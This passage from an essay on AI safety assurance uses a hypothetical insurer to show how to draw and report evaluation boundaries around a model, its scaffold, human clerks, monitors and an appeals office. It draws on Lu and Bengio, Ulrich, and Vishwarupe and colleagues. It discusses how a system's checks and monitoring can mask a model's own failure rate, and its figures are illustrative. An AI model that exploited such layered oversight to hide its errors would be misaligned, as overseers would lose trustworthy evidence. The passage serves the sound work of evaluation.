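In safety engineering, *assurance* means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is safe. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an assurance architecture in which the assurance boundary is "relative". The system under assurance may be a model alone, or an agent with a scaffold, guardrails and a harness (the software that controls its tools and permissions). Engineers surround it with checks such as independent verification and monitoring. The system and its checks can then become the system under assurance at the next level up.

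At the insurer, an engineer could start by testing only the model. The engineer would then add the software that sends each file to a clerk and blocks a denial letter until the hospital's records arrive, and then an outside monitor that samples finished decisions. With each addition, the engineer would test something that had been part of the surroundings in the previous test.

This is a good way of organising tests, because the boundary is explicit and is meant to move. But it does not specify where to stop. In Lu and Bengio's architecture, people define the goals, the unacceptable harms and the acceptable level of risk. An assessor who took all of these as given would test whether the insurer's software stayed within the managers' limits, but not whether the managers had chosen decent ones. To judge the limits themselves, the assessor would need something like Ulrich's list.

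Lu and Bengio also want organisations to be able to compare and reuse one another's evidence, since no single company or country sees enough failures to recognise every emerging risk. Reuse is safe only if the evidence comes with a description of the boundary. A 1% figure from an insurer with careful clerks would mislead another company that uses the same model under a strict quota.

### A procedure for reporting the boundary

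A report should begin by naming the decision it is meant to inform, because different decisions need different boundaries. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model mainly needs to know which recommendations were wrong. A regulator deciding whether the insurer may keep using the process needs to know who remains unpaid after the clerks and the appeals office have done their work. If no decision depends on the report, there is little to guide the choice of boundary, and readers should be wary of the word "misaligned" in its title.

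The assessor then lists the parts inside the boundary, with the person or organisation that controls each, followed by the parts, people and effects left out. The second list is easy to neglect, but Ulrich regards a claim's limitations as one of its most important qualities. Each omission needs a reason that readers can check, such as "we left out delay because the regulator measures it separately", rather than just "delay was out of scope". The report should also record who drew the boundary and who had a chance to object.

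Next, the assessor should state the standard in words exact enough to apply, and record who set it and when. The assessor should also state whether the verdict concerns outcomes, goals or both.

Once the standard is fixed, the assessor gives a verdict for several boundaries, each containing the one before. A reader who sees only that the insurer passes at 1.8% would not know that it fails at 3.6% when the boundary excludes its appeals office. Reporting both results shows how much the company relies on claimants to find its mistakes, and discourages the assessor from choosing a boundary to get a particular verdict. Where the verdict changes, the report should name the part responsible.

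Lastly, the assessor should make claims only about the level tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels. Model-level claims are about what training has produced, response-level claims about answers to fixed inputs, interaction-level claims about how a model works with its users over several exchanges, and deployment-level claims about the whole system in its workplace. Their rule is that evidence from one level is enough only for a claim at that level. This rule is sound, and it also applies from wider levels to narrower ones, so a pass for the whole insurer does not show that the model is any good. Their further rule, that evidence from one level sets an upper bound for wider levels, is not sound.

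### The insurer's report

Vishwarupe and colleagues provide a template with six rows for reporting these things. "Not measured" is an acceptable entry, because it tells readers how far the claim extends. Here is how an assessor working for the regulator could fill it in:

| Row of the template | Entry for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Claim level | Deployment |
| Model-level evidence | Training method: not disclosed. On 10,000 valid claims, the model wrongly recommended denying 4.0% |
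| Interactional evidence | Clerks under the quota overturned 10% of wrong recommendations. Whether the screen helps them check a recommendation: not measured |
| Scaffold | Held fixed, with one set of instructions, one search tool and one screen |
| Deployment context | One claims office on ordinary working days, with the quota in force and the appeals office open |
| Scope of claim | This model, scaffold, quota and appeals office together wrongly denied 1.8% of valid claims. No claim about other offices |

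The table would make it hard for the managers to use the last row to advertise "an aligned AI", because the 1.8% is for people and software combined, and the model's 4.0% is printed above it.

A company could still fill most rows with "not measured", and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the template cannot prevent this. They intend it to expose inconsistency, not to serve as a certificate. If the insurer entered "deployment" in the first row but had no evidence about clerks or appeals, any reader could see that its claim covered more than it had tested.

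The template has gaps that matter more for an insurer than for the research papers it was designed for. It has no separate row for the standard, for the people left out, or for whoever drew the boundary. An assessor can add them from Ulrich's questions:

| Added row | Entry for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether the regulator lets the insurer continue with this process |
| Standard | At most 2% of valid claims wrongly denied after appeals, which the insurer fixed before the test |
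| Nested verdicts | Model alone: fails at 4.0%. With clerks and quota: fails at 3.6%. With appeals: passes at 1.8% |
| Left out | Delay, invalid claims that the insurer paid, the severity of each loss, and hospitals' coding errors |
| Who drew the boundary | The regulator, after comments from the managers and a patients' charity |

The charity could cite the fourth row to argue that eight months without payment should count. The managers might answer that the regulator already publishes waiting times. They would be arguing about a stated omission, and the regulator could settle the dispute by asking for one more figure.

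The entries can also go out of date. If the developer updates the model or the managers raise the quota, the report describes a combination that no longer exists. The assessor should therefore date the report and list the changes that would require a new test.
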